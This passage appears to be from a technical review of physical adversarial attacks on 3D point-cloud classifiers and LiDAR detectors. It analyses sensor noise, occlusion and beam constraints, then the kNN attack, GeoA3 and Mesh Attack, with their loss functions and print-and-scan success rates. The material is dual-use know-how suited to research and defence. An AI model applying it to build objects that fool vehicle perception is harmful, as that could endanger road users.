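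This averaging doesn't prevent the false waves described above. At 10 m, the 2 cm spot would lower the 3.5 cm ridges by only about a third, because it is narrower than they are. At 20 m, the spot is wider than the ridges and would leave about a fifth of their height.

### Errors in the measured range

The manual states a distance accuracy better than 2 cm, at one standard deviation, but an independent test found a larger error with the factory calibration. Gordon and Meidow (2013), in *Calibration of a Multi-Beam Laser System by Using a TLS-Generated Reference*, scanned walls, roofs and ground with an HDL-64E S2 and compared each point with planes measured by a survey scanner whose own noise was about 2 mm. The points scattered around the planes with a standard deviation of 3.2 cm with the factory calibration and 1.7 cm after recalibration. The 3.2 cm figure is probably slightly too low,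 because they discarded points more than 10 cm from a plane when selecting their data.

Other sources give similar figures. *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners* puts the actual noise at 3.0 to 3.5 cm, double the specification. Slides from the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS, 2010) describe the specification as optimistic and give 2.5 cm without further calibration. For the later S3 version, Velodyne claims 2 cm for at least 80% of the lasers and 5 cm or better for the rest in its *HDL-64E S3* data sheet (2018).

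Some published error figures are much smaller but measure something else. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) reports errors of 5.5 mm for the VLP-16 and 9.5 mm for a RoboSense sensor. These describe how closely the measured distances to a wall followed a straight line as the sensor moved from 3 m to 7 m away. They don't measure the scatter of single points, which is what matters for a small bump.

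How much a scan affects an attack depends on the size of the displacement. A 50 cm cube has a radius of 43 cm, measured from its centre to a corner. Xiang and colleagues found that about 80% of points shifted by less than 0.005 of the radius, which on this cube would be at most 0.2 cm, a single step in the sensor's output. A shift of 0.03 of the radius would be 1.3 cm, still within the scatter of the sensor's measurements. Zhang and colleagues allowed vertices to shift by up to 0.1 of the radius, which would be 4.3 cm, more than the typical error of a single point.

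A LiDAR can detect broad changes even when they are no deeper than the noise. At 10 m, it records about 17 points on a dent 20 cm square. If each point had an independent error of 1.7 cm, their average would be uncertain by only about 0.4 cm, and a dent 3 cm deep would stand out.

Calibration errors don't average out over repeated scans. Recalibration removed about 70% of the variance in Gordon and Meidow's measurements, so most of the original scatter came from errors that could be corrected for each laser. Such an error moves a whole row of points on the object nearer or farther in every scan. Two sensors of the same model may have different calibration errors, and an attacker who computes a shape for an ideal sensor, or tests it on a single unit, hasn't tested it against that variation.

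Horizontal angles also have errors, because the sensor measures its rotation with an encoder. Gordon and Meidow estimated a standard deviation of 0.14°, which is 2.5 cm at 10 m and nearly as large as the spacing between beams. The ASPRS slides suggest a much smaller value, close to the 0.025° to which the angle is rounded. Even the larger error mostly shifts points along the surface when a flat face is turned towards the sensor, but near a ridge or an edge it assigns the measured depth to the wrong position.

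### Hidden sides, edges and weak echoes

A LiDAR in one position can scan slightly less than half of a sphere and at most three faces of a box. Occlusion removes entire regions, along with every adversarial feature on them, whereas random deletion, which PointNet tolerates well, leaves some points in every region. The visible features change as the car passes, but an attack that needs features on opposite sides will never have all of them in one scan.

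Bumps also hide parts of the side facing the sensor. If beams arrive at an angle $\alpha$ from the perpendicular, a bump of height $h$ shades a strip of length $h\tan\alpha$ behind it. At 60°, a 4 cm bump shades about 7 cm. An adversarial change to one part of the surface can therefore delete points from another, so each point depends on the whole shape.

When a LiDAR beam straddles an object's outline, part of it hits the object and the rest continues to the background. This happens in a band around the outline as wide as the beam's spot. For a 50 cm square face with open space around it, about 17 beams straddle the outline at 10 m, compared with about 110 whose centres hit the face. At 20 m, about 9 straddle the outline and 27 have centres that hit the face, so edge effects involve a larger share of the points as the car gets farther away.

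Strobel and colleagues explain that when a beam hits both foreground and background, the measured range can be an average of the two, which leaves a false point floating between them. Choosing the first or strongest echo helps, but not if the receiver has already merged the echoes into one. Scanner software then tries to delete doubtful points, but it also deletes some correct ones. The resulting scans have gaps at edges and thin structures. In one of their examples, the scan of a table is missing a leg, so the point cloud looks exactly like that of a three-legged table.

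The evidence comes from scanners used to map rooms and buildings, and the filters on a vehicle's sensor may remove fewer points. But the geometry is the same, and it makes spikes, thin fins and the "sticks" that some point-cloud attacks add hard to record accurately. A simulator that treats each beam as a line will put clean points on these parts, where a real sensor may record points floating off the surface or none at all.

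The object's material also affects the scan. Strobel and colleagues note that dark surfaces return less light, which makes the measured distance less reliable, and that the sensor misses a surface entirely when the echo is too weak to distinguish from background noise. Velodyne rates the HDL-64E's range at 50 m for pavement, which reflects about 10% of the light, and 120 m for cars and foliage, which reflect about 80%. For a surface larger than the beam, the returned light is proportional to reflectivity divided by the square of the distance, so the maximum range should grow with the square root of reflectivity. The range for cars and foliage should therefore be 2.8 times the range for pavement, which is close to the ratio of 2.4 in Velodyne's ratings.

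By the same rule, a surface reflecting only 1% would become undetectable at about 16 m. An ordinary dark print should therefore still be visible at 10 or 20 m when it faces the sensor, while a very dark one might not be at 20 m. This estimate is rough because it applies two ratings for roads and cars to printed plastic, and a plastic that looks black may reflect much more or less at the laser's infrared wavelength of 905 nanometres. Angle also matters for glossy plastic, which reflects part of the light like a mirror, so a slanted face sends that part away from the sensor.

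Some echoes go missing for no evident reason. The PreSIL paper points out that KITTI scans lack some points from surfaces that were within range, and that its own simulated LiDAR doesn't reproduce this. If a detector misses a dark or glossy print designed to evade it, the cause may be the adversarial shape or a shortage of points. Telling them apart requires scanning a plain object of the same size, material and finish at the same place.

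### Point clouds that no object can produce

Most perturbed point clouds have a more basic problem than these losses, because no real surface would make the sensor produce them. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to earlier attacks in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, and Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) designed an attack to address it in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*. Their paper, from a workshop at the NDSS security conference, states that every point must lie on one of the sensor's beams and that each beam can have at most one point.

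If beam $i$ leaves the sensor in the direction $u_i$, a scan can therefore only have the form

$$X = \{\, r_i u_i \,\}, \qquad r_i > 0,$$

with the directions fixed in advance. An attacker who edits the coordinates of 110 points directly controls 330 numbers. An attacker who has to follow the rules controls 110. Measurement errors blur the rule slightly, but the attacker doesn't control them.

The second rule depends on the sensor's settings. Yang and colleagues assume that the sensor keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse. The HDL-64E S3 also has a dual-return mode, which can record two points on one beam, for example where the beam straddles an edge. Even an unaltered ModelNet40 cloud breaks the rules, because it includes points on the far side of the object.

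To keep each adversarial point on a LiDAR beam during optimisation, Yang and colleagues describe it by its range and two angles, and let the optimiser change only the range. They tested this on KITTI scenes against two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, with up to 100 added points. Placing points in the air above an object hid it from PointPillars in 95% of attempts overall and from SECOND in 50%. Placing points on an empty road made PointPillars detect a nonexistent object in 31% of attempts and SECOND in 72%. These digital tests show that keeping points on the beams does not by itself make an attack fail.

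Printed objects are more restricted than the attack Yang and colleagues had in mind, in which a roadside laser transmitter sends false echoes to the sensor. A false echo can put a point in mid-air at any range the attacker chooses, but points from a printed object have to lie on a solid surface, so neighbouring ranges can't vary independently unless the surface has steps or holes. The high success rates for injected points therefore don't show what a printed object could achieve.

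For a real surface, the beam rule combines with the distinction between movement along the surface and away from it. Suppose the attacker shifts a flat patch by $\delta$. If $n$ is the patch's outward normal, a beam that still hits the patch records a change in range of

$$\Delta r_i = \frac{\langle \delta, n\rangle}{\langle u_i, n\rangle}.$$

If $\delta$ lies along the surface, the numerator is zero and the sensor records no change. If the patch moves 2 cm outward and the beam arrives 60° from the perpendicular, the range shortens by 4 cm. Slanted faces magnify the change in range, but a face at 60° receives only half as many points as one facing the sensor. Gordon and Meidow cite an earlier calibration study in which range errors also began to rise at about 60° to 65°.

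### Close-range scanners and denser LiDARs

A close-range scanner avoids most of these problems. The operator can scan the object from all sides and repeat any view that left a gap. The coarser of Huang and colleagues' two scanners had a stated precision of 0.1 mm, while the HDL-64E's points scatter by 17 to 32 mm. A program then picks the classifier's 1,024 points from a dense scan, so the sample can include points from every region. On a sphere 10 cm across, that is about three points per square centimetre.

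At 10 m, an HDL-64E would get only about four points from a print with a 10 cm square face, and at 20 m about one. According to Cao and colleagues, Apollo keeps a candidate obstacle only if it has more than three points. It would therefore ignore the print at 20 m, whether or not the shape was adversarial. A successful scanner test on a tabletop print is evidence that the shape can fool a classifier, but it gives almost no indication of what would happen on a road. To work there, the object would have to be much larger, and the attacker would have to compute its shape for sparse, one-sided scans.

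Other LiDARs can give very different counts. The next table uses the same formula for three of them. The second row is Velodyne's *Puck* (2019), which has 16 lasers spaced 2° apart vertically. For its horizontal spacing, we assume 0.2°, which is within the specified range. The last row is a hypothetical dense sensor.

| Beam spacing, horizontal × vertical | Points on a 50 cm face, 10 m | Points on a 50 cm face, 20 m | Chance of hitting a 1 cm bump, 10 m | Chance of hitting a 1 cm bump, 20 m |
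|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18° × 0.42° (HDL-64E) | 110 | 27 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.2° × 2.0° (Puck) | 21 | 5 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1° × 0.1° (illustration) | 820 | 205 | 33% | 8% |

The average for the Puck at 20 m is misleading because the sensor's rows are 70 cm apart at that range. A 50 cm face gets either one row of about seven points or, in 28% of positions, no points.

The spacing between a sensor's rows at the height of the object matters more than its number of lasers or year of manufacture, and newer sensors don't always have closer rows. In the comparison by Guesmi and Shafique, Velodyne's VLS-128 has 128 lasers, twice as many as the HDL-64E, but spreads them over 40°. Its rows are about 0.31° apart on average, only a quarter closer than the HDL-64E's. Robosense's Helios 5515, from 2021, has 32 lasers spread over 70°, so its average spacing is slightly wider than the Puck's.

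A denser sensor preserves more of the attacker's printed shape, including features that the HDL-64E would usually miss. To be certain of hitting a 1 cm bump, a sensor would need a beam spacing of 0.057° or less in both directions at 10 m, and half that at 20 m. Its beams would also have to be narrower than the HDL-64E's to resolve the bump well. At the HDL-64E's divergence of 2 milliradians, or about 0.11°, neighbouring spots would overlap, and several beams would average the same bump with the surface around it.

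## Smoother point clouds, then a print: the kNN attack and GeoA3

The first groups to print adversarial point clouds attacked classifiers and scanned their prints at close range, so they did not have to deal with a LiDAR's sparse beams. They needed a perturbed cloud that described a buildable surface, which independently shifted points rarely do. Three groups tried to produce such a cloud by adding conditions to the optimisation, and two of them printed the results.

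### Penalising distant neighbours

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, attacked PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that computes features for small neighbourhoods of points before combining them. Later papers call their method the kNN attack, after the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point. It minimises

$$f(x') + \alpha\, D_C(x', x) + \beta\, D_K(x'),$$

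where $f$ is the misclassification loss and $D_C$ is the half of the Chamfer distance that runs from the new cloud to the old one. The new part is $D_K$, which depends on how far each point lies from its neighbours:

$$d_p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in \text{kNN}(p)} \|p - q\|^2, \qquad D_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} w_p\, d_p.$$

The weight $w_p$ is 1 if $d_p$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Tsai and colleagues set the threshold at 1.1 times the standard deviation of all the $d_p$, so only points with unusually distant neighbours add to the penalty.

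The penalty works against stray points but has little effect on roughness. Suppose a point lies on a flat patch, its neighbours are 0.15 away, and the attack raises it by 0.03. The squared distance to each neighbour goes from 0.0225 to 0.0234, an increase of only 4%. An attack can therefore cover the surface with small bumps while barely increasing the penalty. Wen and colleagues later complained that the kNN attack's results looked rugged, as one would expect from this penalty.

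Tsai's group also designed the attack to tolerate some later degradation. Their loss keeps falling until the target class outscores every other class by 15, whereas the loss used by Xiang and colleagues stops falling as soon as the target's score matches the highest of the others. Each optimisation step also uses a different random subset of the points, so the attack can't depend on any particular point being present. This is a limited form of expectation over transformation, because it only varies which of the attacker's points reach the network, whereas a scanner would replace all of them with new points.

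Their rule for inward movement is harder to defend. Scanners can't measure points inside a solid object, so if an offset points inward, the program either cancels it or keeps only the part along the surface. This prevents dents, which a print could preserve, but still lets the attack slide points sideways, a change that is lost entirely in a print.

Tsai and colleagues turned each cloud into a mesh with screened Poisson reconstruction, which requires a normal for each point. They gave each shifted point the average normal of its nearest neighbours in the original cloud. Combining the new positions with the old surface directions probably flattened some of the bumps further. They also deleted loose pieces with fewer than 1,024 triangles.

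### Where the kNN attack lost its effect

Tsai and colleagues measured the attack before and after reconstruction. They took 20 objects from each of six ModelNet40 classes (airplane, bottle, car, chair, monitor and sofa) and attacked each object in three ways, aiming for any wrong class, the class the network ranked second, or a class drawn at random from the remaining 38.

They then sampled each reconstructed mesh by two methods. "Closest" sampling picks the surface points nearest to the attacker's perturbed points. Random sampling ignores the perturbed points, as a scanner would, so only random sampling counts as a resampling test. The table gives the average success rates over the six classes for the version of PointNet++ that takes 1,024 points.

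| Goal of the attack | Digital test | Closest points on the mesh | Resampling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| Class ranked second | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| Random class | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

For random targets, moving the points onto the reconstructed surface lowered the attack's success rate by 11 percentage points, and drawing fresh points lowered it by another 54. These figures suggest that the arrangement of the points mattered more than reconstruction errors, which Miao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both blame for the poor results of this kind of attack. Tsai's group agreed that the arrangement mattered, suggesting that the attack may rely on points placed in vulnerable regions and that an even sample moves most of them elsewhere. Reconstruction may still have lowered the success rate by more than 11 percentage points, because closest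 sampling skips any false bumps that the program created between the attacker's points.

Tsai and colleagues list their method's success rate as 60.8% to 95.3% when they compare it with earlier attacks. Those figures are the averages for closest sampling, and the corresponding range for the resampling test is 6.8% to 50.2%.

The 50.2% is also harder to interpret than the 6.8%. A reconstructed object may get a wrong label simply because reconstruction damaged it, and the paper gives no rates for unperturbed objects put through the same steps. The group chose objects whose surfaces it could reconstruct correctly from the original points, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 6.8% is less affected because its targets were random. If the attack had no effect, the classifier's label would match a target drawn at random from 38 classes at most one time in 38, or 2.6%, and the 6.8%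 is clearly above that. But for a second network, which takes 2,048 points, the random-target rate was 66.3% in the digital test and only 1.9% in the resampling test, which chance could explain.

Success rates also differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. In the resampling test on the first network, 27.8% of the random-target attacks on airplanes succeeded, and airplanes accounted for about two-thirds of all the successes. No attack on a bottle reached its random target, although the network mislabeled 92.5% of the bottles.

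### Ten printed objects

Tsai and colleagues printed ten adversarial objects on a FlashForge desktop printer and scanned them with an EinScan-SE, a close-range 3D scanner. They sampled 50,000 points from each scanned mesh for the classifier. Seven of the ten still fooled the classifier.

Most failures were complex objects, for which the scanner lost most of the points. Cups and bowls also caused trouble because the scanner could not fully capture their inner surfaces. The group also named random sampling as a difficulty, as in the resampling test.

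Ten objects is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for seven successes is roughly 35% to 93%. The paper does not explain how the group picked the objects, or whether a print had to be classified as a chosen wrong label to count as a success. Its main experiment included no cups or bowls, so some of the prints may have come from outside it. Because of these gaps, the 70% can't be combined with the resampling rates to estimate how often the whole process works.

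### Rebuilding the surface at every step

Liu and colleagues reconstruct the surface during the optimisation rather than only at the end. Their alpha-shape attack runs for 100 steps. At each step, it leaves the 524 most influential of the 1,024 points in place and spreads the other 500 over the reconstructed surface.

They allowed a combined displacement of up to 2, nearly seven times the average of 0.30 in the targeted attacks by Xiang and colleagues. If all the points moved equally, each could move about 0.06.

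In digital tests that counted any wrong label as a success, the attack fooled PointNet 97.5% of the time, PointNet++ 98.4% and DGCNN, a network that links each point to its neighbours in a graph, 76.0%. An ordinary gradient attack with the same limit and no resampling reached 99.1%, 100% and 42.0%. Repeatedly replacing half of the points therefore lowered the success rate only slightly on PointNet and PointNet++ and seems to have raised it on DGCNN. Pictures of the results show bare patches on some objects, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fitting a surface to so few points.

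Another of their attacks makes neighbouring points move together without fitting a surface at all. It uses 30 movable "sinks", each of which pulls the points around it. A sink's influence falls with a point's distance $r$ from the sink's starting position as

$$\phi(r) = e^{-(r/\mu')^2},$$

where $\mu'$ is seven times the average spacing between neighbouring points. A point one spacing from the start gets 98% of the full weight, and a point seven spacings away gets 37%. Next-door neighbours therefore receive almost the same pull, which produces a broad bulge or dent instead of a spike. In digital tests, this attack gave at least 99.8% success on all three networks, again with any wrong label counting.

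More recent work has taken the same idea further. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, surround the object with a coarse cage and let the optimiser move only the cage's corners $c_j$. Each point of the object follows as a weighted average,

$$p_i' = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,(c_j + \Delta c_j),$$

and points that lie close together have similar weights $\lambda_{ij}$. Smoothness is then a property of the method itself and doesn't depend on a penalty that the optimiser can trade against success. A deformation of this kind should survive resampling better than thousands of separate shifts, although Tang and colleagues developed it mainly to look natural and to work against unfamiliar networks and defences.

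### GeoA3's curvature penalty

Wen and colleagues kept the separate shifts but chose a penalty that responds to roughness directly. GeoA3 is short for geometry-aware adversarial attack. Its regulariser is

$$C_{\text{Geo}} = D_{\text{Chamfer}} + 0.1\, D_{\text{Hausdorff}} + C_{\text{Curvature}},$$

and the last term compares the local shape around each point before and after the attack. To measure that shape, the program looks from a point $p$ towards each of its $k = 16$ nearest neighbours $q$ and takes the component of that direction along the normal $n_p$:

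$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in \text{kNN}(p)} \left|\left\langle \frac{q - p}{\|q - p\|},\, n_p \right\rangle\right|.$$

On a flat patch, every neighbour lies at right angles to the normal, so $\kappa = 0$. On a curved patch, the neighbours fall away from the tangent plane and $\kappa$ is larger. For each perturbed point $p'$, the program finds the nearest original point $p$ and penalises the change:

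$$C_{\text{Curvature}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p'} \big(\kappa(p') - \kappa(p)\big)^2.$$

It uses the original normal in both cases, which saves recomputing the normals at every step.

The earlier example shows how this differs from the kNN penalty. Raising a single point by 0.03 above neighbours that are 0.15 away changes the squared distances by only 4%, but increases $\kappa$ from 0 to about 0.2. If the whole patch rises by 0.03 together, $\kappa$ stays at 0. The $\kappa$ penalty therefore allows broad deformations and discourages isolated ones, much as surface reconstruction does.

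Wen's group tested the three terms by removing them one at a time. They measured roughness by fitting a plane to each point's neighbours, averaging the neighbours' distances from that plane, and taking the largest average in the cloud. The full method scored 0.097. Without the curvature term the score was 0.106, and without the Hausdorff term it was 0.159, about the same as the kNN attack's 0.160. The curvature term contributed less than its prominence in the paper suggests, at least on this measure. However, the score and the Hausdorff distance both depend on the single worst point, so the test favours the Hausdorff term and may miss a general reduction in roughness.

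Across 1,500 online comparisons, 128 participants judged GeoA3's results closer to the original object than those of the attack by Xiang and colleagues 82% of the time. The participants were looking at pictures of point clouds, though, where roughness is less obvious than on a solid print.

This basic version of GeoA3 succeeded in 100% of targeted digital tests on PointNet, and it was far more effective than earlier attacks against a defence that deleted the most isolated points. But it still lets the optimiser exploit the arrangement of the points, the same weakness that had made the kNN attack lose most of its success. For printing, Wen and colleagues added a penalty on uneven spacing and a rule that removes sideways movement.

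### An even spread of points

The uniformity term comes from PU-GAN, a network that adds points to sparse clouds. Its purpose here is to prevent the attack from crowding points into places where the network is sensitive. The program centres a small ball of radius $r$ on each point and counts the number $m_i$ of points inside. It compares this with an expected count

$$\bar m = \frac{n r^2}{R^2},$$

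where $R$ is the radius of a ball that encloses the object. It also measures the distance $d_{ij}$ from each point in the small ball to its closest companion there, and compares that with

$$\bar d_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{3}\, m_i}}.$$

This is the spacing that $m_i$ points would have if they covered a disc of radius $r$ in a regular triangular pattern. In such a pattern, each point takes up an area of $\tfrac{\sqrt 3}{2}\bar d_i^{\,2}$, and setting $m_i$ of these areas equal to $\pi r^2$ gives the formula. Each ball then has one factor for its count and one for its spacing,

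$$A_i = \frac{(m_i - \bar m)^2}{\bar m}, \qquad B_i = \frac{1}{m_i\,\bar d_i}\sum_{j} (d_{ij} - \bar d_i)^2,$$

and the uniformity term is the average of the product $A_i B_i$ over all $n$ balls.

The count factor $A_i$ grows quickly as the number of points in a ball moves away from its expected value, $\bar m$. With $\bar m = 25$, $A_i$ is 0.04 for a ball containing 26 points and 4 for one containing 35. The spacing factor $B_i$ grows as the points in the ball become less evenly spaced.

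Because the term multiplies the two factors, it is zero whenever either of them is zero. A ball with exactly the expected number of points adds nothing to the penalty, even if the points are bunched on one side. The expected count is also approximate, because it is based on the areas of two flat discs. On a sphere of radius $R$, the true count would be only a quarter as large. Wen and colleagues adjust $R$ in practice, which can compensate for some of this error.

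### Iterative normal projection

Separating movement along the surface from movement away from it is easy once, after the attack has finished. But if the attack has relied on sideways movement, removing it all at the end may leave nothing that works. Wen and colleagues therefore remove it after every step, so that the optimiser has to find a solution without it. For each point, the program repeats this procedure:

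1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the full objective, which moves the point to a provisional position $\tilde p$.
2. Find the nearest point $p$ in the original cloud and compute the offset $\Delta = \tilde p - p$.
3. Keep only the part of the offset that lies along the unit normal $n_p$, and place the point at
$$p' = p + \langle \Delta, n_p\rangle\, n_p.$$
4. Start the next gradient step from $p'$.

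Suppose a step moves a point 0.01 sideways and 0.01 outward from a flat patch. If the point's starting position is still the nearest original point, the projection removes the sideways movement and keeps the outward movement. Over many steps, only the outward movement accumulates. For a cloud of 10,000 points, the attacker then chooses about 10,000 heights instead of 30,000 coordinates.

However, the original point nearest to a perturbed point may not be the one it came from. If two points in the random sample are very close together, a small sideways step can bring one nearer to the other's original position than to its own. The projection then puts both on the same normal line, leaving a gap where the first one was. Some sideways movement therefore remains after projection, as jumps between sample points. The uniformity term discourages these jumps because they make the spacing less even.

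The projection does not make the surface smooth either, because one point may rise while its neighbour sinks. Only the curvature and distance penalties discourage this. The projection allows both dents and bumps, whereas Tsai and colleagues' rule allowed only bumps.

Researchers who want the change to be invisible have good reason to do the opposite. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) describes an attack that moves the perturbed points back onto the original surface.

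### The resampling test on ModelNet40

Wen and colleagues compared the surface version of GeoA3 with the kNN attack on every object in the ModelNet40 test set that the classifier labelled correctly, across all 40 classes. Each attack targeted a wrong class chosen at random for each object. Each cloud had 10,000 points. They used Points2Surf to turn the perturbed cloud into a mesh, then sampled new points from the mesh and passed them to the classifier. The attacks had the following success rates on the new points.

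| Classifier | kNN attack | GeoA3, surface version |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.78% | 19.65% |
| PointNet++ | 6.24% | 11.20% |
| DGCNN | 4.17% | 8.24% |

GeoA3 did better on all three networks by four to five percentage points, which meant a third more successes on PointNet and almost twice as many on DGCNN. Even in its best case, it failed on about four out of five objects. Wen's group called their algorithm "only a small step towards the desired goal".

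All six rates are too high to be accidental. Even if reconstruction had ruined every object, labels unrelated to the attack would have matched a random target at most about 2.6% of the time. The lowest of the six rates is the kNN attack's 4.17% on DGCNN.

The 6.24% that Wen and colleagues got with the kNN attack on PointNet++ is also close to the 6.8% random-target average that Tsai and colleagues reported for their first PointNet++ network. The two groups used different classes and reconstruction programs, so the similarity may be partly luck, but it makes it unlikely that Points2Surf seriously disadvantaged the older attack.

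The sampling method may have helped both attacks. Wen's group used farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. This method covers the surface evenly and tends to include protruding tips that random sampling would often miss.

It is less clear why GeoA3 did better. The comparison doesn't include the basic GeoA3 or a version with only one of the two additions, so the gain could come from the uniformity term, the projection, the curvature penalty or the stronger loss. Smoother results are a less likely explanation, because on PointNet the roughness scores after resampling were 0.102 for GeoA3 and 0.103 for the kNN attack. Reconstruction had apparently removed most of the clear difference seen in the digital clouds.

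Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as a fall from 100% to under 10% in most cases, but only three of the six rates are under 10%. The 100% also comes from a different experiment, in which the basic GeoA3 attacked 250 objects from ten classes using clouds of 1,024 points. When Tang and colleagues reran both attacks on PointNet in digital tests, they got 99.68% for the kNN attack and 100% for GeoA3, but they counted any wrong label as a success. The fall is large, but no published pair of figures compares results for the same objects, targets and version of GeoA3.

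### Fifteen prints and the selection effect

Wen and colleagues printed 15 objects in resin, scanned them and passed the resulting point clouds to PointNet. Eleven of the 15 (73%) still fooled the classifier.

This rate is much higher than the 19.65% in the resampling test, even though printing and scanning can only add further errors, because Wen's group selected the 15 objects from attacks that had already succeeded in that test. If their PointNet matched its published accuracy of 89.2%, the test included about 2,200 objects, and the 15 prints came from the roughly 430 whose attacks succeeded.

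The 73% is therefore a conditional probability, the chance of passing the scanner test given that the object has passed the resampling test. Write $R$ for success in the resampling test and $S$ for success in the scanner test. The success rate of the whole route is

$$P(S) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(S \mid \text{not } R).$$

With the PointNet figures, the first product is

$$0.1965 \times \frac{11}{15} \approx 0.144.$$

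So about 14% of attempts would pass both tests. There is no similar estimate for PointNet++ or DGCNN, because Wen and colleagues report scanner results only for PointNet.

The 14% is a rough estimate, mainly because it relies on only 15 prints. The 95% confidence interval for 11 successes out of 15 runs from about 45% to 92%, so the product could be anywhere from 9% to 18%. This calculation treats the prints as a random selection from the successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues say the selection was random, but the GeoA3 paper says only that its authors selected the prints from the successes. If the authors favored sturdy shapes that were easy to print and scan, the success rate for the rest would be lower.

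The estimate also leaves out the second product in the formula. Some objects that failed the resampling test might have fooled the classifier after printing, because a scan gives the classifier a different set of points. If 5% of those objects did, the total would rise from 14% to about 18%. Nobody printed them, so the actual share is unknown.

Luck in sampling also affects the objects that passed. Suppose an adversarial mesh fools PointNet with half of all possible samples. It has an even chance of entering the pool of successes and, if it does, an even chance of failing the next test, even with a perfect printer and scanner. Some of the four failures may therefore have had nothing to do with printing. Tsai and colleagues reduced this problem in their resampling test by classifying 16 random subsets of each cloud and averaging the results. The GeoA3 paper describes a single new sample per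 mesh.

The 14% applies to an object and target class chosen at random, so it is better suited to comparing methods than to assessing the threat. A real attacker could test many combinations on a computer and print only those that passed. For that attacker, 11 out of 15 is the more relevant figure, because it is the success rate of prints that had already passed the digital checks. At the measured rates, the attacker would have to try about five combinations on average to find one that passed, and would need one or two prints for each success. The attacker's choice is still limited, since none of the 20 bottles in the kNN experiment reached its random target. These prints also only have to fool a known classifier that receives a close-range scan of a single object.

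Wen and colleagues suggested that future work might generate adversarial meshes directly. Zhang and colleagues did this in Mesh Attack and achieved much higher success rates in the resampling test.

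## Perturbing the mesh directly: Mesh Attack and the isometric attack

A mesh already contains the surface that a printer will build, so an attacker who starts from a mesh has nothing to reconstruct. In Mesh Attack, Zhang and colleagues keep the list of triangles $F$ fixed and move only the vertices $V$:

$$M^{adv} = (V + \Delta,\; F).$$

The classifier still needs points, so the program samples them from the current adversarial mesh at every iteration. This avoids two of the ways the kNN attack and GeoA3 lose their adversarial effect. The optimiser works on the same mesh that goes to the printer. Each iteration also draws new points, so an arrangement that happens to fool the classifier does not carry over, and only changes to the surface can accumulate.

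The attacker loses little freedom by perturbing mesh vertices instead of points. A closed mesh with 2,000 triangles, the size used in the main tests, has about 1,000 vertices and so about 3,000 coordinates, roughly as many as a cloud of 1,024 points. But moving a vertex also moves part of every triangle that shares it.

### Passing gradients from points to vertices

The classifier only provides gradients for the points it receives, and the optimiser needs them for the vertices. Barycentric coordinates make the connection. Any point $p$ in a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners,

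$$p = \lambda_1 v_1 + \lambda_2 v_2 + \lambda_3 v_3, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1,$$

with no weight below zero. The program picks the triangle and the weights at random and then treats them as constants. If $g(p)$ is the gradient of the loss at a sampled point, the gradient at a vertex is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_{p} \lambda_v(p)\, g(p),$$

where the sum runs over the sampled points on the triangles that meet at $v$, and $\lambda_v(p)$ is the weight of $v$ in each of them. Suppose a point has weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the first corner by 1 cm raises the point by 0.6 cm, so that corner receives 60% of the point's gradient.

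This gradient is slightly inaccurate for sideways movement. If a vertex slides along a flat panel, the formula moves the sampled points with it, which may appear to lower the loss. But the panel hasn't changed, so the next random sample removes the apparent gain. Mesh Attack can waste steps on such movement but can't rely on it to lower the loss, so it doesn't need a projection like GeoA3's.

### What the three penalties prevent

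Zhang and colleagues minimise the misclassification loss plus a weighted sum of three penalties, $1.0\,l_c + 0.5\,l_{lap} + 0.2\,l_{edge}$. They add the penalties to prevent crossing triangles and "flying vertices", which are single corners far from the rest of the surface. They set the overall weight of the sum by a ten-step search with 1,500 iterations per step.

The first term, $l_c$, is the Chamfer distance between samples of the original and adversarial meshes. It keeps the object's overall shape from drifting but does little about one stray corner. The Laplacian penalty handles stray corners by comparing each vertex with the mean position of its neighbours $N(i)$:

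$$\delta_i = V_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{k \in N(i)} V_k, \qquad l_{lap} = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2.$$

Raising one vertex of a flat, regular patch by $h$ adds $h^2$ to the penalty for that vertex and $h^2/36$ for each of its six neighbours. If the whole patch rises together, only the vertices around its rim add to the penalty.

The remaining penalty has a misleading name. Zhang and colleagues call it the edge length loss, but their formula contains no length:

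$$l_{edge} = \sum_{e} (\cos\theta_e + 1)^2,$$

where $\theta_e$ is the angle between the two triangles that share edge $e$. Two triangles lying flat have an angle of 180° and add nothing. A right angle adds 1, and a complete fold adds 4. This discourages the folds that make neighbouring triangles cross. It offers less protection to thin parts, because the top of a seat can sink smoothly through the underside without any sharp fold.

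Neither smoothness penalty compares the perturbed mesh with the original. Every right-angled edge of an untouched table already adds 1 to the penalty, so the optimiser can lower it by rounding off those edges, which visibly changes the table.

The penalties also affect the success rate. In resampling tests on 250 objects, Mesh Attack fooled PointNet 85.4% of the time with all three penalties. Removing the Chamfer penalty raised the rate to 96.6%, as expected when a restriction is lifted. Removing the edge penalty made almost no difference (85.8%), but removing the Laplacian penalty unexpectedly lowered the rate to 74.7%, probably because the optimiser then puts more of the change into isolated peaks, which random samples often miss. If so, smoothness helps the attack survive resampling as well as improving the object's appearance.

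### Resampling and scanner tests of Mesh Attack

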